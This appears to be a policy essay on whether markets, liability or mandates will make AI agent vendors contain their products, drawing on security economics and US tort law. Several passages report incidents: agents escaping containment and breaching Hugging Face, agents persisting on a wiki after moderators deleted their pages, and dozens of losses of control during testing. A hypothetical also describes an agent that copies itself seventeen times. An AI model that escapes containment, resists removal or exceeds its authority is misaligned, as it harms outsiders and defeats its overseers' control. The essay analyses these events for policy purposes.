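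At least one case became public because outsiders found it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. The wiki's moderators had to delete the pages, and the agents tried to keep going. OpenAI acknowledged in a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It was also still notifying people its models had affected in less significant ways.

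Public databases draw on a wider range of companies but depend heavily on the news. The OECD's incident monitor classifies press reports and uses AI to write summaries. Its entry on the Hugging Face case, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), lists breaches at other companies but adds that "no agents left OpenAI's network". That may mean nobody copied the models themselves elsewhere, but most readers would think the agents' activity stayed inside OpenAI, which is false. The 30-hour figure for the PocketOS outage comes from the same monitor, so it deserves some caution.

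These sources probably give too much weight to dramatic attacks on outsiders, because AI companies searched for those and newspapers wanted to report them. A user who loses a folder of photos rarely makes the news, and a company that wipes its own database has reason to keep quiet. The study of reported OpenClaw failures includes more everyday problems, but it sorts them by type of weakness rather than by who was harmed.

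Harm to outsiders from ordinary products could also go unrecorded, because victims often can't tell that an agent was responsible. Hugging Face detected its intrusion and recognised it as the work of an AI agent. But it had to report the attack to the police without knowing whose agent it was, and five days passed between its public disclosure and OpenAI's, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A small business with no security team would be much less likely to trace the damage to someone else's agent.

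## Does the market supply too little containment?

Vendors probably supply too little of the containment that mainly protects outsiders. The case is weaker for containment that mainly protects the buyer, and some vendors already ship contained agents without a mandate. Economists have spent 25 years explaining why companies sell insecure software, and most of their explanations apply to agents. There is much less evidence on what buyers of agents want and would pay for.

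### When someone else bears the loss

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

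An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Anderson borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian, who was writing about attacks in early 2000 that used hijacked computers to flood websites with traffic. A computer's owner might pay $100 for software that protects the machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop strangers from using it against Amazon. Varian wanted the network operators that carried the traffic to bear the cost, since they could press their customers to install protection or include it in the subscription.

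The owner of an agent with mailbox access is in a similar position, because fraudulent messages from a hijacked agent mainly harm the people who receive them. The owner has little reason to pay for a limit on sending mail, especially one that also blocks messages the owner wants to send.

Vendors respond to what their customers will pay for. In *Information Security and Externalities* (Schneier on Security), the security writer Bruce Schneier explains that a vendor weighs the cost of better security, such as extra developers and a later release, against what insecurity costs the vendor, such as patches, bad press and some lost sales, but leaves out everyone else's losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm from agents often fits that description.

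The size of the externality depends on the type of limit. File limits mostly protect the owner's photos and code, while limits on sending email or publishing software mostly protect other people. Egress control protects both, because stolen keys can hurt the owner and the owner's customers. If externalities are the main problem, we would expect vendors to supply file limits sooner than limits on outgoing messages.

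### Buyers who cannot tell the difference

Even a buyer who would bear all the harm may not get a secure product. The economist George Akerlof explained why in 1970 using the used-car market, and Anderson retells the argument with numbers. Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each are for sale alongside 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't. A buyer facing even odds will offer about $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons stay on the market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000, even though they would have paid more for a car they knew to be good.

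*The Economics of Information Security*, by Anderson and Moore, argues that software buyers have no reason to believe a vendor who says a product is secure, and often the vendor doesn't know whether it is. Buyers therefore won't pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to invest in it.

Agents fit this description well. Two products can both advertise a sandbox even though one covers much less than the other. A buyer would have to read the technical documentation closely to find out, and it may not contain the answer. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, 25 had no published internal safety test results, and 23 had no information about outside testing. People on the other side of a transaction know even less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a company dealing with someone else's agent cannot observe whether that agent is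 well governed.

Certificates could help, but only if they are hard to get for bad products. Anderson compares two schemes for evaluating secure computer systems. Under the older one, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the newer one, the vendor paid for the evaluation and could shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson and Moore cite a study that found a similar problem with website certificates. About 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large provider.

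Simpler information can still improve buyers' choices. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which people could hand tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Without information about quality, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing an accuracy score, one of two measures of quality, was enough to help other participants avoid most lemons. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons.

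The score helped less when lemons dominated the market. Even participants who saw both measures delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, so they lost some of the benefit of good systems. The experiment also dealt with quality that mattered to the person choosing. A label on an agent might help buyers protect their own files, but it gives them no new reason to protect strangers.

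### Users first, security later

Software often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch products. Such markets tend to produce a dominant company, so releasing a product early can matter more than making it secure. Anderson describes the resulting policy as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational in many markets.

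A company building a platform also has to attract other developers, who don't want security to make their work harder. Microsoft's Windows NT had access controls, for instance, but most applications ran with administrator rights or needed equally powerful services, so the controls often made no difference. Anderson and Moore write that platform vendors commonly ignore security while they are winning the market, then add too much later to lock customers in.

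Agents depend on other developers in much the same way. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI products to outside tools. A strict default can break some of those connections. Someone comparing two agents will notice when a blocked address makes a task fail, but not that the block might have prevented a leak months later. A vendor may therefore leave containment off even if its customers would eventually be glad to have it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider version of this problem, in which companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to less cautious competitors.

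### A model with four numbers

A simple model shows how these problems differ. Let *B* be the expected harm that containment prevents per user per year, including harm to outsiders. Let *c* be the friction it causes, such as blocked tasks and time spent changing settings. Society gains from containment if *B* is greater than *c*.

The buyer makes a different comparison, because the buyer bears only a share *a* of the harm and perceives only a fraction *p* of the risk. The market supplies containment if

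*a* × *p* × *B* > *c*

The table uses invented numbers, in dollars, with *B* always at 30.

| Situation | *a* | *p* | *c* | Benefit the buyer sees | Market outcome | Society's net gain from containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harm falls on outsiders | 0.3 | 1 | 12 | 9 | Off | 18 |
| The buyer bears most of the harm and sees it clearly | 0.6 | 1 | 12 | 18 | On | 18 |
| The buyer bears most of the harm but sees half the risk | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12 | 9 | Off | 18 |
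| Friction costs more than the harm | 0.6 | 1 | 35 | 18 | Off | −5 |

Containment with a total benefit of 30 and friction of 12 gives society a net gain of 18. But when most harm falls on outsiders and the buyer bears only 0.3 of it, the buyer's benefit is 9, which is less than the friction, so the buyer turns containment down. If the buyer's share doubles to 0.6, the benefit rises to 18 and the market supplies containment. If that buyer notices only half the risk, the perceived benefit falls back to 9 and the market no longer supplies it. If friction is 35, it exceeds the total benefit, so leaving containment off is the right decision even when harm to outsiders is fully counted.

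In three of these four cases, an outside observer would see an agent without containment and couldn't tell from the default alone whether the buyer was ignoring other people's losses, misjudging the danger or making a sensible choice.

The fraction *p* can also reflect doubt about whether the product works, which is how this model represents the lemons problem. A buyer who fully understands the danger but sees only an even chance that the advertised sandbox works will value it at half of what a working one would be worth.

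### Why one remedy will not fit every failure

Better information cannot help when most of the harm falls on outsiders, because the buyer here already knows the full risk. Containment would be worth paying for only if the buyer bore more than 40% of the harm. The natural way to change the incentive is to make either the buyer or the vendor legally liable for the damage. A liable vendor would have a reason to contain its product.

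The buyer who sees half the risk needs better information. If *p* rises above two-thirds, the perceived benefit exceeds 12 and the buyer turns containment on. Liability could also work here, but less efficiently, because the buyer underestimates the chance of having to pay. At *p* = 0.3, even a buyer who bore all the harm would see a benefit of only 9. If the buyer doubts that the sandbox works, credible proof such as an independent audit is needed, because warnings about danger won't help much.

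Competition for users adds a cost that the formula leaves out. Suppose the buyer bears most of the harm and sees it clearly, so containment is worth 18, and it costs 12 in friction. The vendor also expects to lose 8 per user in sales to a rival whose product feels smoother in a trial. That raises the total cost to 20, so the vendor leaves containment off. The lost sales aren't a loss to society, because the rival gains them. A rule that binds every vendor would remove the fear of losing sales this way, so this is the market failure that a containment mandate fits best.

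Better engineering might make a rule unnecessary. If friction fell from 12 to 8, the market would supply containment in both cases where it was wrongly left off.

When friction exceeds the harm, any remedy that forces containment makes things worse. A law would apply to people in all four situations, and their preferences vary widely. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey in which 203 Americans set permissions for an imaginary personal assistant. People disagreed with each other, and the same person might share their location with one app but not another. Letting users loosen the default reduces the damage, because someone who faces high friction then loses only the time it takes to change the settings.

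The drawback of that flexibility is that a default changes neither *a* nor *p*. A buyer who sees a benefit of $9 and friction of $12 still gains $3 by turning containment off. Containment will stay on only if turning it off takes more than $3 worth of trouble, or if the buyer never thinks about it. A mandate with an easy opt-out therefore relies mainly on people leaving settings alone.

### What recent economics says about agents

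*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) starts from the cost of checking an agent's work, which is not in the four-number model. More computing power makes it cheaper to automate a task, but checking the result takes experienced people and costs more when mistakes take a long time to appear. As the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of checking, companies find it profitable to use agents whose work nobody can afford to check. The companies keep the savings, while much of the risk falls on others.

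The paper calls this hidden cost a "Trojan Horse" externality and writes it as

*X* = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

Here *L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share that people can check, and *τ* measures how closely agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. In an invented example with 100 units of work, *s* at 0.6 and *τ* at 0.9, the hidden cost is 4. If the amount of work doubles and *s* falls to 0.4, the hidden cost triples to 12, even though the agents are no worse.

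Containment limits what an agent's bad work can affect, though it doesn't show whether the work is good. It is therefore most useful where checking the work is too expensive. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may miss the same errors. This is a reason to prefer a sandbox to a second model that reviews each action. But much of the hidden cost in their theory comes from work that only looks right, such as code with a subtle flaw, and a sandbox wouldn't stop that.

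Their diagnosis supports a mandate more than their remedy does. They want policy to rely less on prescribing conduct and more on making companies pay for the risks they create. They favour liability, insurance or financial guarantees, and legal protection for systems with strong audits and ways to undo mistakes. Requiring a sandbox would be closer to prescribing conduct.

A more recent theory is somewhat favourable to the market. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose agents divide computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, assumes each agent's objective includes both the company's profits and the agent's score on the unauthorised task.

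Prices limit, to some extent, how much computing power the agents divert. When the agents divert more, companies have less use for workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which weakens the incentive to divert still more.

Shared risk, by contrast, leads companies to use too little containment. The more computing power all the agents divert, the higher the chance of a loss that hits every company. If that chance is *q* and a fraction *ρ* of income survives the loss, companies can expect to keep 1 − *q* + *ρq* of their income. With a 10% chance of a loss that leaves 60% of income intact, they can expect to keep 96%. No single company's agents change *q* noticeably, so each company treats it as fixed, and nobody pays for raising it. A higher *q* also makes useful work less rewarding compared with the unauthorised task, so the agents divert more.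 As a result, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

Companies in the model can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to their agents, but the model doesn't include sandboxes. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification in every company at once can make people better off. Adding verification without moving spending from AI capacity may not, because wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. In a version with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity helps in one industry and does harm in the other, so a uniform rule could have unexpected side effects.

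Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values for the one-industry model. Their central estimates produced a single outcome, with fairly little diversion and little added danger from shared risk. These estimates are a weak basis for policy, but they illustrate that an externality can be small.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly assumes in its model that the harm agents do to platforms and third parties falls as the agent's provider invests more, but that each additional unit of investment reduces it by less. If the harm starts at 20, for example, the first unit might cut it to 10, the second to about 6.7 and the third to 5. Vendors that have already made the cheapest improvements for their own reasons may therefore have removed most of the harm to outsiders.

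### The case that the market is enough

In *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, Dourado (2012) writes about computer security in general and calls it "a colossal error" to see an externality and conclude that the market has failed. A market fails only if people don't make a trade that would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

Following the economist Ronald Coase, Dourado gives the example of a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. Suppose a fence would cost less than the damage and only the rancher may build one. If the rancher is liable, he builds it to avoid paying for the damage. If he isn't, the farmer pays him to build it. The fence goes up either way, as long as the two can bargain cheaply. If the fence would cost more than the crops are worth, nobody should build it.

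Where bargaining is too difficult, a business may handle the problem itself. A bar owner decides whether to allow smoking, and has reason to choose well because smokers and non-smokers are both potential customers. An employer can likewise decide how to contain its staff's agents, because it bears the loss when the agents damage its data. Companies can also write containment into contracts with their suppliers, and the rental companies that relied on PocketOS could in principle have asked for it.

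Dourado's most useful argument for this debate is that buyers already prevent some harm for their own benefit. A company that stores customers' data has to protect its systems to stay in business, and those precautions protect the customers too. In the four-number model, *B* should therefore count only what containment adds to such precautions. If a company already runs its agent on a spare machine with narrow credentials, *B* might be 5, and a sandbox that adds 12 in friction would be a waste.

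Companies that sell agents also have reputations to protect. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey in which people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for an agent, although trust did not predict how much they would pay. In an experiment described in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), buyers were willing to pay for a clear promise of security. Participants could bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. Their average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, so they seem to have considered nearly the full economic cost of a leak.

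Large customers such as banks can press vendors directly, and vendors that want their business have a strong reason to listen. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet (2025), the chief information security officer of the bank JPMorganChase, asked software suppliers to treat security as at least as important as new products. Opet wanted security built in or enabled by default, with continuous evidence that it works, and urged other customers to reject risky ways of connecting services.

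Containment can also be a selling point, since it spares users many approval prompts. If the time saved on prompts outweighs the time lost to blocked actions, *c* is negative. The vendor then has a reason to supply containment even if its customers don't care about outsiders and underestimate every risk.

### Where the bargaining breaks down

These arguments work best when the victim has some relationship with the buyer or the vendor. The farmer knows whose cattle are in the field, but people who receive a fraudulent email from a hijacked agent didn't know the agent existed, so they couldn't have paid its owner to contain it. They also can't avoid the agent the way non-smokers can avoid a smoky bar, because they don't choose which agents their contacts use.

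How much a business's own precautions protect others also varies. File limits that a business adopts for its own sake may also protect its customers' records. But it gains much less from stopping its agent from spreading malicious code to strangers, so Dourado's argument is weaker for that kind of harm. He also doubts that regulators would know which neglected precautions to require. That objection applies less to agents, because sandboxes and egress control are familiar tools that some vendors already ship.

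A contract can make a party pay for accidents it has no means to prevent. Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider it unclear in *An Economy of AI Agents* how reliably users will be able to control what an agent does. A small company that accepts responsibility in the vendor's standard terms may have no realistic way to meet that responsibility.

Insurance could help, since insurers can charge more for badly contained agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers also have unusually good reasons to study failures that affect many agents at once, which no single company would pay to research. But these failures are the hardest to insure. Anderson and Moore explain that attacks on widely shared software can produce claims from many customers at the same time, which raises premiums and keeps the insurance market small. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed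 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so one weakness could affect much of the market.

Reputation has limits as well. In his essay, Schneier observes that companies often find it cheaper to endure occasional bad press than to design security in from the start. A later essay on Schneier on Security notes that the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed computers around the world in 2024, cost the company only a fraction of what it cost the global economy.

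### What vendors' defaults suggest

The vendors of Codex and Claude Cowork are competing hard for users and still contain these products by default, which is evidence against the view that the market supplies too little containment. Anderson and Moore describe vendors that ignore security until they have won the market, but that pattern doesn't fit either product well.

Claude Code serves much the same developers as Codex and does similar work, but its sandbox on a laptop is optional, while Codex's is on by default. Both groups of developers should face broadly similar friction from a sandbox and similar harm without one, so at least one vendor may have misjudged what its customers need. Alternatively, the products may differ enough in design to justify different defaults. Opponents of a mandate can reply that this variety is healthy, because a developer who wants containment by default can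 choose Codex.

Anthropic's different choices for its two products make more sense in the model. Office workers who cannot read commands are likely to underestimate the risk, so leaving containment to them would work badly. Developers understand the danger better and often need wider access, which increases the friction containment causes them. But their expertise does not help outsiders, because developers leave outsiders' losses out of the calculation even when they understand them.

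OpenClaw fits the prediction that vendors protect the owner first. It tightened its default on who may give the agent orders, which mainly protects the person running it. It did not tighten its default on where the agent may send messages, which leaves other people exposed. However, one project cannot prove the prediction, and convenience would also explain the choice. Codex goes against the pattern, since turning off the network for commands protects strangers as well as the user.

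### What corporate buyers seem to ask for

If business customers were successfully demanding containment, it should be most visible in the products they buy. The AI Agent Index provides a rough test. Of its 30 agents, 25 had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, a common audit of how a company protects data. But for the office platforms, 66% of the safety and evaluation fields had no public information, compared with 44% for chat products. Many of the office platforms also leave guardrails to the customer.

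Corporate buyers therefore seem to be getting certificates and adjustable settings, with much less sign of containment that is on by default. That may suit a large company with its own security team, and vendors may share more details privately. A small business that buys the same product gets the same optional settings but has no one to configure them.

The JPMorganChase letter can be read as evidence for either answer. A powerful customer wants secure defaults, but private negotiation had not delivered them across its suppliers. Opet wrote that fierce competition had led vendors to put features ahead of security, and that companies often had little choice but to rely on a few leading providers. His letter is about online business software in general and mentions agents only as something that makes the problem grow. Still, a company with ten employees is unlikely to negotiate a better default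 if a bank of that size has to ask in public.

The studies of willingness to pay leave a larger gap, because none of them let people buy a limit on an agent that would mainly protect strangers. The data-security label promised complete protection, which no real sandbox can provide, and it protected the buyer. Varian's $100 and $1 were illustrations, so we can still only guess how much buyers would pay to protect strangers, which is the most important number in the externality argument.

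Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025), in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, argue that American regulators still have substantial work to do before they regulate cybersecurity to correct perceived market failures. For agents, some of that work would be simple. OpenAI could publish how many Codex users remove the sandbox and how soon, and Anthropic could publish how many Claude Code users turn theirs on. If most Codex users kept the sandbox but few Claude Code users enabled one, friction would be a poor explanation for why Claude Code users leave it off.

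## Would liability for damage be enough?

Liability alone would probably not be enough. A vendor that had to pay for all the harm its agents cause would have good reason to ship containment, and no regulator would need to tell it which kind. American law currently lets vendors avoid much of that cost. Tougher law would help when a large company injures a victim who can identify it and afford to sue, but it would do little about vendors that cannot pay or harm that nobody can trace to a vendor.

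### How a bill for damage produces containment

Suppose a vendor's agents cause $5 million of damage a year and the vendor has to pay for all of it. Egress control would cost $1 million a year and prevent $3 million of the damage, so the vendor adds it. A stricter version would cost another $2 million and prevent only $1 million more, so the vendor leaves it out, which is also the right choice for society. A regulator would have to know all these figures to write an equally good rule, and the figures differ between products.

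The example assumes strict liability, under which the vendor pays for damage however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. That test requires the vendor to add egress control but not the stricter version, so the vendor makes the same choice under either rule. The vendor bears the remaining $2 million of damage under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence.

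A vendor that leaves containment off could be found negligent even if its rivals do the same. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios. A vendor that leaves its sandbox off while a competing product such as Codex ships with one on would have a weaker defense than the tug owners had.

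### What a victim runs into

A customer usually has a contract with the vendor, and software vendors commonly supply their product "as is" and cap damages at what the customer paid over the past year. Under such a cap, a developer on a $20-a-month plan could recover at most $240, however many photos the agent deleted. American courts usually enforce these caps between businesses, though often not in cases of gross negligence. Delta Air Lines put its losses from CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta go ahead with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass.

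Those terms do not bind outsiders, but outsiders face a different obstacle, the economic loss rule. In most American states, a person who sues for negligence can recover for an injury or damaged property, and for income lost as a result, but not for lost money alone. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California applied the rule to businesses near a gas leak in Los Angeles. The businesses had lost their customers when thousands of residents moved out, but they could not recover because they had suffered no physical damage. The car rental companies that lost the use of PocketOS's software probably could not recover either. Courts have not settled whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

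In some cases, product liability would spare victims from proving carelessness, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's guide *Agentic AI Part II* explains that it developed around tangible goods and fits software awkwardly. Courts have started to extend it to software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app. A bill called the AI LEAD Act would settle whether product liability covers AI systems by classifying them as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office.

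A company whose systems an agent has broken into might use hacking law instead. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, but it rules out suits over negligently designed software. Proving intent is also difficult when no person chose the target. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the intent requirement, written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws. He thought state tort law, which covers civil wrongs, was flexible enough to help.

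A victim with a sound legal claim still has to show whose failure caused the loss. If the rental companies sued over the PocketOS outage, the model's maker, the vendor, the hosting provider and PocketOS itself could each blame the others.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. Srinivasan (2026) objects that the law assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, and wants lawmakers to require infrastructure that makes agents' actions traceable.

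*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard it could be to trace damage to whoever is responsible. In its imagined case, a user lets an agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and works with three other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and the rest report that they followed instructions. The paper proposes a new kind of company, run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people, in which every official action carries a digital certificate that can be traced to the owners.

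Some legal scholars think existing law needs less change. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises work by Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, who argues that tort law needs targeted changes and that AI raises special problems only in certain cases, such as complex systems. But an agent that combines one company's model with several other companies' tools may well be such a system. In December 2026, Rossini still saw essential gaps in the law, especially for the companies that develop the models (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*).

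### The cases against OpenAI

Two lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents will test parts of this law, though Hugging Face is not the plaintiff in either. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued in September 2026. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The complaint relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but the non-profit must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

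California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights shared by a whole community. The state therefore avoids some of the usual obstacles, such as having to find an injured customer or add up anyone's losses. The complaint also makes the externality argument that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

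The financial threat is hard to judge because it depends on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger penalty, and an order to surrender profits could be larger still.

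The state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Anyone harmed in one of the others may not know whom to sue. Both lawsuits also concern how OpenAI tested its models, so a win for either plaintiff would not directly set a rule for the defaults in products on sale.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell offered four tests for whether the law should make people pay for harm after it happens or set safety rules in advance. Liability is attractive if the people creating a risk know more about it than a regulator does, if they can pay for the harm, if victims are likely to sue, and if the courts cost less to run than a regulator. For AI agents, the answers depend heavily on who the vendor is.

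| Test | Large laboratory | Start-up | Unpaid open-source project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The laboratory | The start-up knows its product but often not the model | Contributors know the code but not how people run it |
| Can the supplier pay? | Yes, short of a catastrophe | Often not | No |
| Will victims sue? | If they can trace the harm | Less often, since there is less to win | Almost never |
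| Which system costs less to run? | Liability, if serious harm is rare | Unclear | Neither works cheaply |

*Knowledge* is the best argument for liability when the vendor is a large laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic can study records of how their agents behave, while a regulator would see little unless the companies shared those records. A start-up that builds on someone else's model has less information, and OpenClaw's contributors could not see who had put a gateway on the public internet. A regulator could still require a familiar precaution, such as a sandbox, without being able to predict exactly what an agent will do.

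The three suppliers differ most clearly in their *ability to pay*. Suppose a start-up has $2 million in assets and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. A sandbox costing $100,000 a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $250,000 of damage a year on average, so it is worth having. But the start-up can't lose more than its $2 million, so the sandbox would only reduce its expected payment from $20,000 to $10,000 a year. The start-up therefore has no financial reason to buy it. A large laboratory facing the same risk would save the full $250,000 and would buy the sandbox.

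*The chance of a lawsuit* can undo that result. If victims sue the laboratory in only one case in four, its expected saving falls to $62,500, so it leaves the sandbox off too. Shavell says victims may not sue because the harm is spread among many people, takes years to appear or is hard to attribute. At least the first and last reasons apply to hijacked agents. Courts could make up for the missing lawsuits by quadrupling damages in the cases that are brought, but they would have to know how many victims had not sued.

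*Administrative cost* usually favours liability because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to supervise safe and unsafe companies alike. A containment default is cheaper to supervise than most safety measures, but a regulator would still struggle to find and monitor thousands of hobby projects.

Volunteers can't pay damages, and they might stop publishing if a containment rule were too demanding. But OpenClaw had already built a sandbox and left it off. Turning it on would not have required a large budget, though it would have added friction for users.

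### What formal models of software liability find

Economists have compared liability and standards for ordinary software, and the best-known results are not encouraging for liability alone. The main comparison is Terrence August and Tunay Tunca's *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (2011). August summarises the model in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*.

In the model, a vendor sets the price of its software and, in the long run, decides how much to invest in security. When the vendor releases a patch, users decide whether to spend the time and money to install it. Users who don't patch make attacks more likely for everyone else. Some attacks are "zero-day", meaning they exploit a flaw before any patch exists. The model compares three policies: making the vendor pay for users' losses from zero-day attacks, making it share the cost of patching, and requiring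 a minimum level of security during development.

Making a vendor pay for users' losses usually leaves society worse off, even when it leads the vendor to invest more in security. The vendor raises its price to limit the number of users who might claim, so fewer people benefit from the software. Security standards work well when zero-day attacks are unlikely, because vendors then have too little reason to make software secure. When zero-day attacks are likely, sharing patching costs works better because it encourages users to protect themselves, which also protects other users. A vendor could share these costs by offering a discount to customers who agree to patch.

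A user who leaves an agent's sandbox off is a little like one who doesn't patch software, since both save themselves trouble and expose other people to risk. For agents, August's discount would be a cheaper subscription for customers who keep containment on. The objection to paying for losses applies less well to agents, because it concerns payments to users, whereas the main worry about agents is harm to people who don't use them. If using an agent harms strangers more than it benefits the customer, a higher price that discourages that use is an improvement.

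Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, reaches a different recommendation by letting the vendor spend money either on preventing attacks or on finding and disclosing flaws before attackers exploit them. After a disclosure, expert users can take precautions at some cost to themselves, but other users never do. Lam ignores prices and assumes that there is only one vendor and that courts can observe all the spending.

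Full liability fails here because the vendor pays for users' losses but not for their precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users lose $100 if attackers find a flaw first. If the vendor finds it first, users spend $40 on precautions and lose only $20. A fully liable vendor saves $80 by finding the flaw, while society saves only $40 once precautions are counted. The vendor therefore spends too much on finding flaws, and because it expects to limit the damage later, it spends too little on preventing attacks.

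Making the vendor pay for only half the losses would reduce its saving to $40 and correct the spending on flaws, but it would also give the vendor even less reason to prevent attacks. Lam proposes combining partial liability with a minimum standard of prevention.

For agents, the comparable danger is that a vendor limits its liability by burying users in approval prompts, which take up the users' time rather than the vendor's. Prices would restrain this in practice, because annoyed customers can leave. The case for combining the two policies is more persuasive than the exact result, because a standard can require prevention and liability can encourage precautions that the standard leaves out. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also calls for more work on combining different forms of liability for autonomous AI.

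### The American safe harbour that never arrived

The US government once planned such a combination for all software. The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed legislation that would make vendors liable for failing to take reasonable precautions and stop those with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. Responsibility would fall on the companies best placed to prevent harm, not on volunteers whose open-source code ended up in commercial products.

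In return, vendors that met a stated standard of care in developing and maintaining secure software would get a safe harbour from liability. The administration planned to base the standard partly on secure development practices published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It consulted legal scholars in 2024 but left office in January 2025 without getting a law through Congress. President Donald Trump has since urged restraint on AI regulation, citing competition with China.

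Since 2018, Ohio law has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach. A safe harbour for agent vendors could work similarly, with default containment as one of the conditions. Vendors could still ship without containment, but they would face the full risk of damages.

The main weakness of a safe harbour is that a vendor has little financial reason to do more than it requires. If the standard called for file limits but not egress control, a vendor could meet it and remain protected when its agent sent a customer's data to a thief. A safe harbour also offers nothing to a vendor that victims could not successfully sue anyway, so Congress would have to create the liability first.

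### Bills on agents in Congress

In autumn 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, put forward the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover hacking by agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced the bill, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse, 2026) described it the next day as a plan.

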